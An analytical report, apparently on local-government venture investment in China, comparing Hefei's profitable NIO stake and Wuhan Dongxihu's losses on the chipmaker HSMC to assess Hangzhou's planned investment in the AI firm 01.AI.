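The investors received 24.1% of the business at a publicly disclosed price, according to China Daily's *Nio announces 29b-yuan partnership in Anhui* (2020). NIO contributed 4.26 billion yuan in cash, along with operations valued at 17.77 billion yuan. CnEVPost's *NIO to acquire 3.305% of NIO China's stake for RMB 5.5 billion* (2021) reports that this valuation was 85% of NIO's recent average market value, so the city's group bought at a discount.

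According to Gasgoo's *After Hefei, Who Is the Next "Master Strategist"?*, Hefei took only 65 days to get from a framework agreement to the final contract, and had a large team of investment firms, technical experts, lawyers and accountants check the deal. Lee described about a month of talks with Hangzhou.

NIO's share price then rose more than tenfold in 2020. In February 2021 NIO agreed to buy back 3.305% of the Chinese business for 5.5 billion yuan. That stake had cost a little under 1 billion at the original price. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Hefei sold most of its holding within a year of buying it, for up to 5.5 times what it had paid. The South China Morning Post quoted the city's Party chief as saying, "From our investment in NIO, we ruthlessly made money."

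Hefei's timing mattered as much as its choice of company. NIO had an adjusted net loss of 6.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024. In February 2025, two firms controlled by Hefei and Anhui invested another 2.8 billion yuan in NIO's Chinese business for a stake of about 4.9%, according to TechNode's *China's NIO receives investment from local government funds* (2025). That implies a value of about 57 billion yuan, roughly a third of the value implied by the 2021 buyback, so Hefei would have made much less if it had held on to its shares.

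Hefei's investment in NIO is famous because it worked, so its return is weak evidence of what an average city should expect. Other cities can still learn from how Hefei checked and priced the deal.

### How a Wuhan district lost money on a chip factory

Wuhan's Dongxihu district did far worse with the chipmaker Hongxin, or HSMC. The district and a private Beijing company founded it in November 2017. The Beijing company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of the shares, and the district put in 200 million for the rest, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*. Officials expected the factory to create 50,000 jobs and produce goods worth 60 billion yuan a year.

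The district paid, but the private partner never put in its 1.8 billion, according to corporate records seen by the South China Morning Post. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reported that a district-owned company took over the whole business in November 2020. When South China Morning Post reporters visited in March 2021, the buildings were unfinished and the project had not made any chips.

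The district's full loss is uncertain. Its documented stake is 200 million yuan, but ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist* describes a district persuaded to invest billions. Some of the land and buildings may have kept their value.

The district could have reduced the damage by paying in instalments, each due only after its partner had paid its own share. It could also have done a basic background check on the partner's founder, Cao Shan, who introduced himself to potential investors as a vice president of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to KrASIA.

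### Which findings apply to 01.AI

Hangzhou's investment is unlikely to work as a signal the way Beraja and colleagues describe. The effect was strongest for companies with little track record, whereas 01.AI has a famous founder and had received investment from Alibaba three years earlier. A state shareholder could still reassure investors who worry about whether officials will approve a listing.

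The advantage of local investors applies even less to 01.AI, because the company was based in Beijing as it grew. Once the headquarters moves, a database might record a Hangzhou company with Hangzhou investors, but those investors would still lack years of local knowledge about it.

01.AI only partly fits the usual pattern of state investment. Cheng and colleagues found that government funds prefer older companies with more capital. 01.AI is close to a listing but only three years old. They also found that after 2014, government investment grew nearly twice as much in deals that included a private fund as in deals without one. 01.AI has not named any private investor in this round.

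Counts of software products and patents are poor measures of a company that earns money by installing software and adapting other developers' models. 01.AI could double its profits without a new patent, or release several products and have no customer renew a contract. *Government Venture Capital* reports benefits for businesses connected to funded companies through supply chains, but this finding is of limited help here. 01.AI buys little that Linping's factories make, so any gain for the factories would have to come from using its software.

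The experiment with fund managers is more relevant to the planned joint fund than to the investment in 01.AI, because it tested the relationship a professional manager would have with Linping as a limited partner. The results of Colonnelli and colleagues suggest that a district's money does not necessarily deter managers, but the best private ones may stay away if officials want a say in each investment.

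Gong's findings suggest that Hangzhou and Linping will be less eager than private investors to exit if 01.AI's listing is delayed beyond 2027. This would help 01.AI more than taxpayers, since a patient investor can hold a poor investment for too long.

Hefei's investment in NIO is a weak guide to what Hangzhou's shares in 01.AI will return. NIO's parent was already listed in New York, so it had a market price and could raise money to buy out the city when that price rose sharply. 01.AI has neither advantage yet. NIO also makes cars in Hefei, which gives suppliers a reason to set up nearby, while a software company can serve its customers from almost anywhere.

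Hongxin's failure is an even weaker guide to the chance of losing money, because 01.AI has working products and reports 250 million yuan of audited revenue. But Dongxihu put in 200 million yuan, which is also the lowest sum consistent with 01.AI's announcement. Paying in instalments would protect Linping against a broken promise too.

The biggest gap in the research is that neither Beraja and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues separate companies that started in a city from those that moved there for an investment. If 01.AI hires 100 people in Linping instead of Beijing, a comparison of cities would count those jobs as created by Hangzhou's investment.
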